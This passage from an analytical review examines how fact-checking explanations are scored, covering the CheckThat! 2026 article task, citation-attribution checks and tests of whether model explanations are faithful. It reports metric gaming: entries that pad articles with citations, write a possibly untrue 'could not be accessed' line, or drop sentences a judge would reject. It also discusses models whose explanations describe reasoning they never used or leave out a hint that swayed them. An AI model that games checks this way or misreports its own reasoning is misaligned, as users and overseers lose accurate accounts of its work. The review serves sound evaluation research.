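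An explanation of a wrong label can contain true statements, so it doesn't always deserve a score of 1. The judge's prompt also included the predicted label, which may have biased it toward accepting the conclusion. But if the judge had checked explanations carefully against the charts, a system with so many wrong labels should have scored clearly lower than JustiLM.

Word overlap favours familiar wording more directly. GPT-4o's own explanations scored 18.2 on ROUGE-L for the AI charts, compared with 34.5 for MEVER, even though GPT-4o had drafted the references. Zhang and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's low score to its wrong labels. That can't be the whole reason, because GPT-4o also scored lower on Mocheg, a dataset of claims from fact-checking sites, where its labels were slightly better than MEVER's. With the correct evidence, its label score was 48.7% compared with 48.3%, but its ROUGE-L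 score was 17.8 compared with 24.5. MEVER had trained on each dataset's explanations and could learn their usual length and phrasing.

The judge in M2-Verify partly separates good writing from accuracy. For the Qwen model's general explanations, it gave 6.80 for clarity but 3.99 for correctness. Averaging all five criteria would hide much of that difference, because clarity and relevance can be high when the facts are wrong. The judge also gives all five ratings in a single response, and its prompt names the criteria without defining them, so a high rating on one could raise the others.

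One of Qwen2.5-VL's explanations has a serious fault that a judge could find only by looking at the graph it describes. The claim is that an error measure in a simulation of a star falls from above 10⁻⁶ at the start to below 10⁻⁶ after 10 milliseconds. The model supported this claim by repeating the caption's phrase "convergence to zero", without checking either value on the graph. It also inserted a Chinese phrase into an English sentence, a less serious fault that any reader would notice.

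A simple way to test a judge would be to change one decisive number in a sound explanation and see whether the correctness rating falls while the clarity rating stays the same. Neither Ansari and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report such a test.

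## CheckThat! 2026: scoring a full fact-checking article

CheckThat! 2026 Task 3 gives every system the correct label and has it write an article justifying that label. The score therefore depends only on the explanation, whereas in M2-Verify it is unclear whether the models were explaining the correct label or their own predicted label.

CheckThat! is an annual competition for fact-checking software. In *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026) describe writing the article as the last step of a fact-checker's work, a step that earlier editions had left out. A system receives the claim, its label, the name of whoever made the claim, and the sources the original fact-checker consulted. It doesn't search for evidence or choose a label, so it has no decision of its own that the article could describe faithfully or unfaithfully.

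The training and validation claims come from WatClaimCheck, a dataset that pairs each claim with the published fact-check and the web pages it cites. Most of the 1,158 test claims come from ExClaim, the dataset built to test JustiLM, and the rest from the fact-checking site Snopes. *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (Hasan, Anik and colleagues, 2026) reports that a test claim has 7.8 sources on average and a reference article of about 2,100 words.

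Some of the sources are poor material for an article. The example on CheckThat! Lab's *Task 3* page is a false claim that the Indian site OpIndia had reported Greta Thunberg's real name as Ghazala Bhat. The four sources for this example are three links to tweets and a Facebook search page. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* examined a sample of 200 claims and found that their sources ranged from one word to 148,000 words.

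### The four parts of the score

The final score is the plain average of four numbers:

1. **Entailment** compares the article with the reference. The scoring program cuts both into chunks of three sentences, and RoBERTa, an entailment model, estimates how likely one chunk is to entail another.
2. **Citation recall** is the share of cited sentences that their sources support. Llama 3.2, a language model with only 1 billion parameters, reads the sentence and the sources and answers yes or no.
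3. **Citation precision** is the share of cited sentences that pass this test and also need every source they cite. A sentence with one source always gets the same result for precision and recall.
4. **Evidence coverage** is the share of the supplied sources that the article cites at least once.

For entailment, let the system's article have m chunks g and the reference n chunks r, and let p be RoBERTa's probability for a pair:

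E = ½ · [(1/m) · Σᵢ maxⱼ p(gᵢ, rⱼ) + (1/n) · Σⱼ maxᵢ p(rⱼ, gᵢ)]

The first half is high if everything in the system's article has a match in the reference, and the second is high if the system's article covers everything in the reference.

The organisers define coverage on the task page as the share of sources "correctly cited", but Hasan and colleagues describe a simple count, regardless of whether the source supports the sentence citing it.

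Suppose the claim is that a city cut its bus budget by 30% last year, and the label is "false". Source A is the city's accounts, B is a newspaper report about the new timetable, and C is a union leaflet stating that 30% of night routes ended and that the timetable changed in March. Sources D and E contain nothing useful. A system writes six sentences, and the judge gives these answers:

| Sentence | Supported? | Every source needed? |
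|---|---|---|
| A councillor said the city cut its bus budget by 30%. | Not checked | – |
| Spending fell from 50 million to 45 million (source: A). | Yes | Yes |
| That is a cut of 10%. | Not checked | – |
| The councillor may have meant night routes, 30% of which ended (source: C). | No | – |
| The new timetable began in March (source: B; C). | Yes | No, B is enough |
| The claim is false. | Not checked | – |

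Two of the three cited sentences pass for recall (0.67) and one passes for precision (0.33). The article cites three of the five sources, so coverage is 0.60. For entailment, suppose the article's two chunks have best-match scores of 0.5 and 0.3, and the reference's three chunks have 0.4, 0.2 and 0. These average 0.40 for the article and 0.20 for the reference, so E, the mean of the two, is 0.30. The final score is (0.30 + 0.67 + 0.33 + 0.60) / 4, or about 0.475.

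The calculated cut of 10% settles the claim but has no citation, so the judge never checks it. Only the entailment score could reflect a mistake in that figure, which is a small part of one chunk. The sentence about night routes would help a reader understand how the error arose, but it lowers the score because the leaflet doesn't mention the councillor.

Now suppose the system adds "Other sources were consulted (source: D; E)," which tells the reader nothing new. The judge rejects this sentence, which lowers recall to 0.50 and precision to 0.25, but coverage rises to 1. The final score rises to about 0.50, even if the sentence forms a third chunk that matches nothing in the reference and E falls to 0.23.

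### Second place with fixed templates

Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at CheckThat! 2026*, describe the University of Technology Sydney entry, which came second of 11 teams with no model-written prose. It works as follows:

1. A template supplies an opening sentence and a conclusion.
2. For each source, the program copies the first sentence that isn't a menu item or similar clutter.
3. It puts "According to" and the website's name in front, and the citation at the end.
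4. It asks Llama 3.2, with the same prompt that the scoring program uses, whether the source supports the copied sentence. If the answer is no, it tries the next sentence. If none passes, it keeps the first.

For the bus claim, such an article might report that, according to the city's website, the council published its accounts on Tuesday, without mentioning the 50 million or the 45 million.

Galat and Rizoiu also give the official results. These are the rows for the top three teams, the team with the best entailment score, Hasan and colleagues' SourceMinds, and the organisers' baseline, which simply prompts GPT-5-mini to write the article:

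| Rank | Team | Entailment | Precision | Recall | Coverage | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outsider | 0.278 | 0.671 | 0.671 | 0.563 | 0.546 |
| 2 | UTS | 0.341 | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.996 | 0.484 |
| 3 | DS@GT | 0.295 | 0.240 | 0.276 | 0.902 | 0.428 |
| 5 | UCPH RMT | 0.364 | 0.144 | 0.174 | 0.993 | 0.419 |
| 8 | SourceMinds | 0.245 | 0.337 | 0.339 | 0.394 | 0.329 |
| – | Baseline | 0.298 | 0.223 | 0.240 | 0.329 | 0.272 |

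UTS scored 0.062 below the winner and 0.212 above the baseline. Coverage accounts for 0.167 of its lead over the baseline, because UTS writes one sentence per source and is therefore unlikely to miss any.

Galat and Rizoiu tried using language models for the writing, and the score fell each time. Articles written entirely by Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters scored 0.026 lower than the basic templates on 29 claims. Those written by the 30-billion-parameter version scored 0.070 lower than the finished system on 50 claims. Galat and Rizoiu conclude that a larger model widens the gap, but the finished system scores about 0.027 higher than the basic templates, so the larger model's loss against those templates would be nearer 0.04. With so few claims, the remaining difference between the two models may be chance. Having the larger model write only the introduction still lowered the score by 0.011.

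Formatting explains part of this. The program recognizes a citation only if it has exactly the required form, which a template always produces but language models sometimes get wrong. An outside system that Galat and Rizoiu examined failed the format check on 5 of 20 articles.

The rest comes from the fact that adding anything beyond a copied sentence can lower the score. When Galat and Rizoiu added one template sentence to the introduction, entailment fell by 0.032, because text without a match in the reference lowers the average. Naming the fact-checker inside the cited sentences lowered the citation scores by 0.037, because the sources don't mention who reviewed the claim. Every sentence that combines two sources or explains how a fact bears on the label carries the same risk.

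### How good is the citation judge?

The UTS results also suggest that the judge makes many mistakes. Apart from the website's name, each cited sentence in these articles is copied from the cited page, so the page almost always supports it. Yet the official citation scores were only 0.299, so the judge or the software that finds citations apparently rejected about 70% of them. Some of these failures may come from the software, which the organisers corrected before the final scoring. Galat and Rizoiu call the judge "generous", which is hard to reconcile with such a high rejection rate.

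On 3,372 validation claims, the system's basic templates scored 0.496. Adding "According to" and the website's name raised the citation scores by 0.035 and the final score by 0.020, although readers could already see the source in the citation. Replacing copied sentences that the judge had rejected with others from the same page raised the citation scores by 0.031. Both the old and the new sentences were copies, so the gain reflects the judge's preferences more than any improvement in grounding. With both changes, the system scored 0.524.

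Galat and Rizoiu tried a model that ranks sentences by their relevance to the claim, but the judge accepted its choices less often than the pages' opening sentences. They suggest that opening sentences tend to make sense alone, while the relevant ones are often longer and full of qualifications. A fact-checker, however, would nearly always want the relevant sentence.

The entailment score doesn't correct for this. UTS came second on it, and the winner scored below the baseline. Galat and Rizoiu think RoBERTa responds to wording typical of fact-checks, such as "According to". Or the reference articles may quote the same sources, so copied sentences match them. In either case, an article can score high without arguing for the label.

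### What the winner and two other teams did

Outsider cited only 56% of the sources, but the judge accepted 67% of its cited sentences. Compared with UTS, it lost 0.108 points of final score on coverage and 0.016 on entailment, but gained 0.186 on the two citation scores. Galat and Rizoiu suspect it dropped citations that the judge was likely to reject. They haven't tested this, and the leaderboard scores are also consistent with Outsider simply writing better-supported sentences.

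The scoring rules favour dropping sentences that the judge rejects. Suppose an article has one sentence for each source and the judge accepts a fraction a of the sentences. Keeping every sentence gives precision and recall of a each and coverage of 1, for a sum of 2a + 1. Dropping the rejected sentences gives precision and recall of 1 each and coverage of a, for a sum of 2 + a. The final score rises by (1 − a) / 4, as long as at least one citation remains and entailment doesn't change. For UTS, where a is about 0.30, the gain would be 0.175, more than enough to win.

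In the extreme case, an article could consist of one cited sentence that the judge accepts. With eight sources, it would score (1 + 1 + 0.125) / 4, or 0.53, even with an entailment score of zero, which would beat every team except the winner. Entrants had the scoring program, so they could check in advance which sentences the judge would accept.

The third-place team, DS@GT, used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to write the articles. Its program discards sources that are nearly empty or have little similarity to the claim, then adds a sentence listing them as sources that "were consulted but could not be accessed". This can be untrue, since the program had the text of some of these pages and discarded them as irrelevant. If the article mentions a source without citing it properly, the program adds a bare citation at the end. The team acknowledges that these steps serve the score and don't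 reflect real use of the sources. Coverage accounted for 0.143 of the team's 0.156 lead over the baseline.

DS@GT also compared a plain prompt with one that told the model to write towards the given label. On 200 development claims, the second prompt raised the final score from 0.313 to 0.430. Nearly all the gain was in citations and coverage, while entailment rose only from 0.298 to 0.311. The team suggests that a model that doesn't have to work out the conclusion can focus more on its citations. That may be right, but the prompts may also have differed in other ways, such as how they explained the citation format.

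SourceMinds's process comes closest to how a person might write the article. It selects evidence, plans three to six supporting points, and uses Qwen2.5 32B to write 250 to 450 words. If the draft has too few citations, the model revises it. An entailment model then adds missing citations and removes unnecessary ones. The prompts also instruct the writing model to report any conflict between the evidence and the label instead of explaining it away, which is valuable when the label might be wrong.

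The judge accepted more of SourceMinds' citations than of UTS's, but SourceMinds finished eighth. It had selected only the ten most useful passages, and its lower coverage lowered its score by 0.15, almost the whole gap between the two teams. Its articles were also much shorter than the references, so many reference chunks had no match.

No part of the main score measures whether people find the articles useful. Struß and colleagues planned a secondary ranking of writing quality, in which an LLM judge would compare pairs of articles, but no human ratings. Earlier results give a reason to collect them. Sahnan, Corney and colleagues (2026), who first proposed the task, found that machine-written articles lag considerably behind those by experts. Their system, QRAFT, did better than its rivals on automatic measures, but professional fact-checkers still preferred the human articles. According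 to Hasan and colleagues' summary of the experts' comments, the machine-written articles contained relevant facts from the right sources but lacked an argument connecting those facts to the label.

### Hiding the citations

Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, had already proposed another way to check citations. They hide the citations to one piece of evidence and ask a judge to work out where they belong:

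1. A language model receives a claim, its label and numbered passages of evidence, and writes an explanation that cites the passages.
2. The researchers choose one passage and delete its number wherever the explanation cites it.
3. A person or a language model reads the passage and the whole explanation, then selects every sentence that should cite it.
4. The researchers compare the selected sentences with those that originally had the citation, using an F1 score.

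One claim is that Facebook will donate a dollar each time someone shares a photograph of a sick boy. According to passage 9, Facebook doesn't make donations based on shares. When the passage's number is hidden, a reader should select the sentence that repeats this fact. If the reader also selects a second sentence, which originally cited something else, precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67.

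Xing and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write explanations for 100 claims from PolitiHop, a dataset based on PolitiFact articles. Five crowd workers judged one hidden passage for each explanation. GPT-4 did best, with F1 scores of only 0.63 and 0.74 under two ways of choosing the evidence.

The researchers then gave the same task to automatic judges and measured their agreement with people using Krippendorff's α. GPT-4 reached 0.65, the other five language models 0.51 to 0.59, and two entailment models 0.34 and 0.29. The entailment models likely scored lower because they process each sentence alone, without the context needed to resolve a phrase like "such posts", while the language models receive the whole explanation. These figures somewhat overstate agreement because Xing and colleagues pooled the five workers' selections and treated all wrong sentences as the same answer. Two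 judges who chose different wrong sentences could therefore count as agreeing.

### Does it matter who selects the evidence?

In half of the experiments, the writing model received passages that people had selected for PolitiHop. In the other half, it selected its own. For GPT-4's explanations, people and the GPT-4 judge disagreed about which was better:

| Judge | F1 with human-selected evidence | F1 with machine-selected evidence |
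|---|---|---|
| People, one passage per claim | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4, one passage per claim | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4, every passage | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Xing and colleagues conclude that human-selected evidence is essential for better explanations, and that people missed this because they checked only one passage per claim. But the GPT-4 judge favoured human selection even when it checked one passage, as did the other five language models. The disagreement is therefore at least partly due to whether people or models did the judging, and the conclusion relies on the models' results.

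According to the GPT-4 judge, 31% of GPT-4's explanations cited every passage accurately with human-selected evidence, compared with 9% with machine-selected evidence. The drop is partly due to the number of passages. An explanation counted only if every passage reached an F1 of 0.6, and GPT-4 selected about five passages per claim, while people selected three. If each passage had the same independent chance of passing, the extra passages alone would lower 31% to about 15%.

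### What the protocol would catch

DS@GT's articles contain two kinds of padding that raise coverage in the shared task. One is a sentence that cites discarded pages as sources that "could not be accessed", and the other is a set of bare citations at the end. Hiding the citations would expose both, because a reader would have no reason to connect the cited pages with those parts of the article.

The protocol can also detect missing citations, whereas the shared task's judge checks only sentences that already have a citation. In the bus article, a reader given the city's accounts might select the uncited sentence about a 10% cut as well as the one with the two amounts. That would lower precision and show that the calculation needs a source. The reader also sees the whole article, so a sentence that begins with "That" is no harder to judge than any other.

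However, UTS's templates would probably do very well, because copied sentences are the easiest to match with their sources. The website's name would also reveal the answer unless the researchers hid that too. The protocol can't penalize a system for leaving out a source, so it would still need a measure of coverage.

Checking whether a reader can restore the citations is weaker than the shared task's judge at catching wrong details. If the bus article said that spending fell from 50 million to 40 million, when it actually fell to 45 million, a reader would still recognize the city's accounts as the source and restore the citation correctly. A judge that compares the sentence with the accounts might catch the error. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they don't test whether explanations are factually correct.

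## Testing whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its label

Suppose the claim is that a bridge reopened in May, and the evidence is a council notice that traffic returned on 4 May. A model answers "supported" and explains, "Traffic returned on 4 May, so the bridge reopened in May." The label is right and the notice supports the explanation. But the model may have answered "supported" only because the claim contains no word like "not", and then written a sensible sentence about the notice. The explanation would then be unfaithful, because it describes reasoning the model didn't use.

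### Why a reference explanation can't reveal this

Two models could write the same sentence about the bridge even if one reached its label by comparing the dates and the other relied on the absence of the word "not". Any comparison with a reference would give both explanations the same score because it uses only their text.

Scoring explanations against a reference can reward the less faithful one. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that a reference explanation argues for the correct label. A model that chooses the wrong label therefore gets a higher BLEU score for an explanation that supports the correct label than for one that accurately describes how it reached the wrong one.

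Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found that the same change to a prompt could make explanations more like human ones but less faithful. Ten Llama and Qwen models labelled film reviews and e-SNLI pairs, then tried to change their own label by editing each text as little as possible. The edit serves as the model's explanation of what its label depends on, and it is faithful if the model changes its label when given the edited text. When prompts told the models to identify the key reasons for their label before editing, the edits overlapped more with the words that people had marked as important but changed the label less often.

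Larger models made more successful edits, and their edits were also closer to the human annotations. So similarity to human reasons is related to faithfulness, but a system can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

### Inserting a word that changes the label

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, change the input and check whether the explanation reflects the change. In the bridge example, the test might insert "fully" to make the claim "The bridge fully reopened in May". The notice doesn't mention whether every lane opened, so the model might switch to "not enough evidence". If its explanation is then "the notice gives no date for the end of the repairs", it leaves out the word that changed the label, and the test counts it as unfaithful.

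To find such words, the researchers trained a small language model to propose insertions and tested four candidates at each of four random positions. They also tried random adjectives and adverbs. An input counts against the model if any insertion changes the label but does not appear in the new explanation.

In one e-SNLI pair, the premise describes a man in a black suit and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model labelled the pair neutral. When the hypothesis was changed to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model correctly switched to contradiction, but its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", did not mention the suit's colour.

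The table gives the highest rates among four model designs, all built on T5, a language model from 2019. CoS-E contains common-sense questions, and the task in ComVE is to identify which of two sentences violates common sense.

| Dataset | Inputs where an insertion changed the label | Share of these where an explanation omitted the word | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 67.3% | 55.0% | 37.0% |
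| CoS-E | 67.5% | 87.5% | 59.0% |
| ComVE | 61.8% | 84.0% | 51.9% |

No design was consistently more faithful than the others. On e-SNLI, the test found unfaithful explanations for 35.6% of inputs when the model wrote its explanation before choosing the label, and for 31.1% when it chose the label first. Researchers had hoped that writing the explanation first would help, but the explanation-first model could also read the original sentences when choosing its label, so it didn't have to rely on its explanation.

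These percentages don't estimate how many of a model's ordinary explanations are unfaithful, because the test examines explanations for altered inputs and makes many attempts on each input, where one failure is enough to count. The inserted word may also change the label indirectly, by drawing the model's attention to another part of the text. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this but expect it to be rare.

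The test is also easy to pass by repetition. An explanation that copies the whole claim will always contain the inserted word, even if it gives no reason for the label. The stock phrases that e-SNLI tried to remove would do very well on this test.

A second test from the same study uses the explanation to build a new input. One model labelled a pair neutral, with the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." When the researchers gave it the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat", it predicted entailment, so the stated reason hadn't led it to the neutral label. Nearly all e-SNLI explanations follow known templates, but the method also needs two parts of the explanation to be complete sentences. This was the case for only 39% to 45% of the test pairs, depending on the model, and about a fifth of those explanations were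 unfaithful by this test.

### Predicting the label from the explanation

A useful account of how a model works should help someone predict what it will do. Hase and colleagues therefore trained a second model, called a simulator, to predict the first model's label, whether or not that label was correct. In the bridge example, the simulator would predict the label from the claim and the notice, then predict it again with the explanation added.

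An explanation could help someone guess the model's label simply by giving it away. For example, "The notice supports the claim" reveals the label without giving a reason for it. This is called label leakage, and it is hard to avoid because good explanations usually make the conclusion clear. Hase and colleagues estimated that about 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI reveal the label.

They handle this by scoring leaking and non-leaking explanations separately. For each input i:

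- aᵢ is 1 if the simulator predicts the model's label from the input and the explanation, and 0 otherwise.
- bᵢ is 1 if it predicts the label from the input alone, and 0 otherwise.
- kᵢ is 1 if it predicts the label from the explanation alone, which means that the explanation leaks the label, and 0 otherwise.

If n₀ explanations don't leak the label and n₁ do, the leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) score is:

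LAS₀ = (1/n₀) · Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ), over inputs with kᵢ = 0
LAS₁ = (1/n₁) · Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ), over inputs with kᵢ = 1
LAS = ½ · (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

With invented figures for 100 explanations, the calculation could look like this:

| Explanations | Number | Right guesses without the explanation | Right guesses with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak the label | 90 | 81 | 89 | +8.9 points |
| Don't leak it | 10 | 6 | 5 | −10 points |

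Overall, the explanations raise the simulator's accuracy from 87% to 94%. But they help only when they reveal the label, so LAS is (8.9 − 10) / 2, or about −0.6 points.

Hase and colleagues tested four T5 designs on SNLI, again in 2020. LAS is in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Source of explanations | LAS | Simulator's accuracy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 ± 2.0 | 98.4% | – |
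| One model, explanation written without the label | −15.8 ± 1.8 | 93.7% | 19.5 |
| One model, explanation written to fit its label | 4.3 ± 4.1 | 99.97% | 19.4 |
| Separate models, explanation written first | 0.6 ± 0.9 | 93.9% | 20.0 |
| Separate models, one explanation written for each possible label | 6.7 ± 4.5 | 99.8% | 20.9 |

The first two models in the table have almost the same BLEU score, but their LAS scores differ by 20 points. Without the label, the model often wrote explanations that misled the simulator about which label the model would choose.

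Crowd workers' ratings of the explanations, on a scale from 1 to 5, didn't track LAS either. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave the label away. When three of the researchers replaced the simulator for 600 examples, their scores had a correlation of only 0.29 with the simulator's, so the choice of simulator matters too.

LAS also depends heavily on a few unusual explanations. If 97% leak the label, the other 3% determine half the score.

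A more basic problem is that an explanation can help with prediction without being faithful. A model that chooses a label because of the word "not" can then write a good argument for that label, which helps the simulator even though the model never used the argument to choose. This may partly explain why both designs that generated explanations to fit a label scored higher than their counterparts.

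### Damaging the reasoning

When a model writes its reasoning before its label, researchers can alter that reasoning and have the model answer again. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) popularized several versions of this test. Suppose the model writes this reasoning about the bridge: "Repairs began in March. Traffic returned on 4 May. That is in May, so the claim holds."

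| Change | Altered reasoning | Result that counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | "Repairs began in March." | The label changes |
| Add a mistake | "Repairs began in March. Traffic returned on 4 June." | The label changes |
| Replace it with filler | "..." | The label changes |
| Paraphrase it | "Work started in March, and vehicles were back on 4 May." | The label stays the same |

The first three changes remove or damage information that the model should need if it relied on its reasoning. Paraphrasing changes only the wording, so a different label would suggest that the model was responding to something other than the meaning.

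Lanham and colleagues found that models' dependence on their written reasoning varied greatly between tasks. It was highest on a set of algebra problems and a set of logic questions, perhaps because the models couldn't answer these well without writing out the steps. It also varied with model size and wasn't closely related to how much reasoning improved accuracy. A gain such as GPT-4o's on FinDVer is therefore weak evidence of how often its labels depended on what it wrote.

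These tests are harder to interpret in fact verification because the evidence stays in the prompt. If someone replaces the reasoning about the bridge with dots, a capable model can still read the notice and answer "supported". The original reasoning would then count as unfaithful, even though the model may have compared the same dates both times. An unchanged label shows only that the model didn't need to write the reasoning down.

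### Comparing the words behind the label and the explanation

CC-SHAP, from Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, estimates how much each input word contributes to the label and to the explanation. It uses Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a word to different combinations of the other words. The score is the cosine similarity of the two sets of contributions:

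C = Σ aⱼbⱼ / (√Σ aⱼ² · √Σ bⱼ²)

Here aⱼ is word j's share of the influence on the label and bⱼ is its share of the influence on the explanation. The score is 1 if the proportions match and can fall to −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose the model has learned to associate "reopened" with supported claims. Using just three words from the bridge claim, the contributions might be:

| Word | Influence on the label | Influence on the explanation |
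|---|---|---|
| bridge | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| reopened | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| May | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The score is about 0.45. The explanation draws mostly on the date, but the label hardly depends on it. Unlike the earlier tests, this one gives a score on a continuous scale and works even when no label changes.

A high score can still be misleading, because a model can use the same word differently when choosing a label and when explaining it. It could choose "supported" because claims with "May" were usually supported in its training data, then write an explanation that compares the dates. Both outputs would depend on "May", but the model would not have compared the dates to choose its label.

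Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests of this kind measure self-consistency (whether a model's outputs fit together) rather than faithfulness. Sun (2026) reviews the tests in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, and notes that they don't establish whether the same internal computations produced the label and the explanation.

Some newer tests look inside the model. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal values during one run with values from another and measures the effect on its output. The test compares the internal values that matter for the answer with those that matter for the explanation. Other researchers try to erase the knowledge stated in a reasoning step from the model's parameters and check whether its answer changes. Sun reports that erasing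 irrelevant or shuffled text can also change the scores substantially, which is a problem for this method too.

### Testing the tests on edited models

Normally, no one can check whether a faithfulness test gives the right result, because no one knows how the model reached its label. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tried to solve this problem by giving models a known reason for an answer.

Researchers might edit one model to encode that Rihanna is a researcher and another to encode that she is a lawyer. Both models then answer "No" to "Is Rihanna a singer?" The explanation that she is a researcher should be faithful for the first model and unfaithful for the second, and the reverse should be true of the explanation that she is a lawyer. Both explanations support the same answer, so checking which one fits the label can't distinguish them.

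Zaman and Srivastava then measured each test's diagnosticity, the share of pairs in which it scores the faithful explanation higher than the unfaithful one:

D = (1/N) · Σ I(F(eᵢ⁺) > F(eᵢ⁻))

N is the number of pairs, F is the faithfulness score, and eᵢ⁺ and eᵢ⁻ are the faithful and unfaithful explanations in pair i. A perfect test would score 1, and random scores would give about 0.5.

They applied seven tests to two small open models, using CC-SHAP both for explanations written after the answer and for reasoning written before it. These are the results on the fact-checking task:

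| Test | Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) | Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting words | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 | 0.077 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.554 | 0.540 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | 0.559 | 0.598 |
| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.752 | 0.416 |
| Replacing it with filler | 0.824 | 0.280 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 |
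| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 |

The filler test looks excellent on Qwen and much worse than chance on Gemma. Paraphrasing is more stable, but it picks the faithful explanation only about 56% of the time. The researchers also used three other tasks: completing analogies, counting objects and answering multi-step questions. Only paraphrasing scored above 0.5 on every task with both models, but its scores were significantly above chance in just five of the eight combinations of model and task.

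Word insertion and simulatability score near zero because they give only a pass or a fail here, so both explanations in a pair often get the same result, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. A test that always ties scores 0, but it would score 0.5 if a coin toss settled each tie. These two tests are therefore uninformative about the pairs, but they don't systematically rate the unfaithful explanation higher.

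The figures for other tests also fell when the researchers converted those tests to pass or fail. On Qwen, the filler test fell from 0.824 to 0.008 and the paraphrasing test from 0.561 to 0.278. The higher figures are based on the change in the model's confidence in its answer, which can differ between two explanations even when the answer stays the same.

### Why a test can do worse than chance

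Some of the altered texts are so odd that a change in the answer may have nothing to do with faithfulness. In one example, a model is given the false fact that the baseball player Satchel Paige plays hurling, an Irish sport. It writes that he "plays the sport hurling, not baseball", and its confidence that he doesn't play baseball is 96%. The test cuts this reasoning off in the middle of a word, leaving "Satchel Paige profess", and the confidence drops to 5%. The false fact is still in the prompt, so the broken sentence itself may have caused the drop.

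A test's outcome also depends on how it converts confidence into a score. The results in the table count any change in confidence, up or down, as evidence of faithfulness. In an object-counting example, replacing the reasoning with filler raised the model's confidence from 85% to 95%, which would have counted in the reasoning's favour even though the model was more confident without it. A revised analysis by Zaman and Srivastava counts a rise against the explanation and ranks the filler test best overall. Their later work also uses a single set of three dots as filler, because repeated filler gave less reliable measurements.

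Small changes in the model can affect a test's score just as much. The filler test scored 0.824 on the base version of Qwen but 0.299 on the same-sized version trained to follow instructions, so a test that works on one version may need checking again on another.

### What the edited models leave uncertain

In the main experiment, "editing" a model meant putting the new fact at the start of its prompt. This is convenient, but the model may not use the fact, or may combine it with information about Rihanna from its training. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. On the fact-checking task, it nearly always did. This check is weak because an explanation that repeats a sentence from the prompt tends to be more probable anyway.

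They also tried changing the model's parameters. With this change, the score for cutting the reasoning short fell from 0.752 to 0.484 on Qwen, and the score for paraphrasing fell from 0.561 to 0.478.

The explanations were also synthetic. The researchers supplied them, so they knew what each one said, but the model hadn't produced them. If the model that represents Rihanna as a researcher is given reasoning that calls her a lawyer, it may use that reasoning to answer "No". The supposedly unfaithful explanation would then have influenced the answer, and a test that correctly detected this influence would be marked wrong.

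When Qwen's own explanations replaced the synthetic ones, the filler test's score fell from 0.824 to 0.475 and the cutting-short test's score fell from 0.752 to 0.504. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that synthetic explanations are still a strong alternative because the two kinds of explanation give results that correlate at 0.90 across tests on the fact-checking task. But that correlation comes almost entirely from the word insertion and simulatability tests, which score near zero with both kinds. Without them, the correlation is about −0.4, so synthetic explanations are a poor guide to which of the remaining tests works best. Qwen's own explanations aren't a fully reliable standard either, because no one can be sure they are faithful.

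The task also differs from most fact verification because it consists of yes-or-no questions about well-known facts, with no document to read. The inserted fact serves as evidence, but it is a single sentence that settles the question. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how the tests would perform on a long financial report or conflicting web pages, but it does show that a good score on any of them isn't proof of faithfulness without independent support.

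### The tests disagree with one another

Faithfulness tests that measure the same quality should mostly agree on which explanations are faithful. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) used two such tests to choose which of a model's own explanations to include as examples in later prompts. They found that the tests "can disagree substantially" and that the disagreement affected both the choice of explanations and how much those explanations helped. Choosing the most faithful explanations brought small gains on average but sometimes lowered performance, depending on the test, the task and the model.

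One common test adds a hint to the prompt. In fact verification, the hint might be "A colleague thinks the claim is false." If the hint changes the model's answer but the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation is judged unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, by Zaman and Srivastava, reports that many explanations that failed this test on multi-step questions passed other tests, including more than half in some models.

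They argue that the hint test doesn't distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. A short text can't list everything that influenced a model, so it may leave out the hint and still describe other influences correctly. They also found that models mentioned the hint much more often when allowed to use more computation for their answers.

The distinction is reasonable, but leaving the hint out of an explanation can still matter a great deal. If a model changes its label because of a colleague's opinion but explains the new label with dates from a notice, the reader doesn't learn why the label changed. Passing another test doesn't fix this, especially since those tests have trouble recognizing faithful explanations in the edited-model experiment.

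In Sun's thesis, training a model to score better on one test that alters its reasoning didn't consistently improve its scores on others. Sun concludes that the tests capture different aspects of faithfulness and that researchers should report several of them. Several scores are better than one, but they can't be combined into a verdict until it is clearer what each one measures.

### Are explanations of right labels more faithful?

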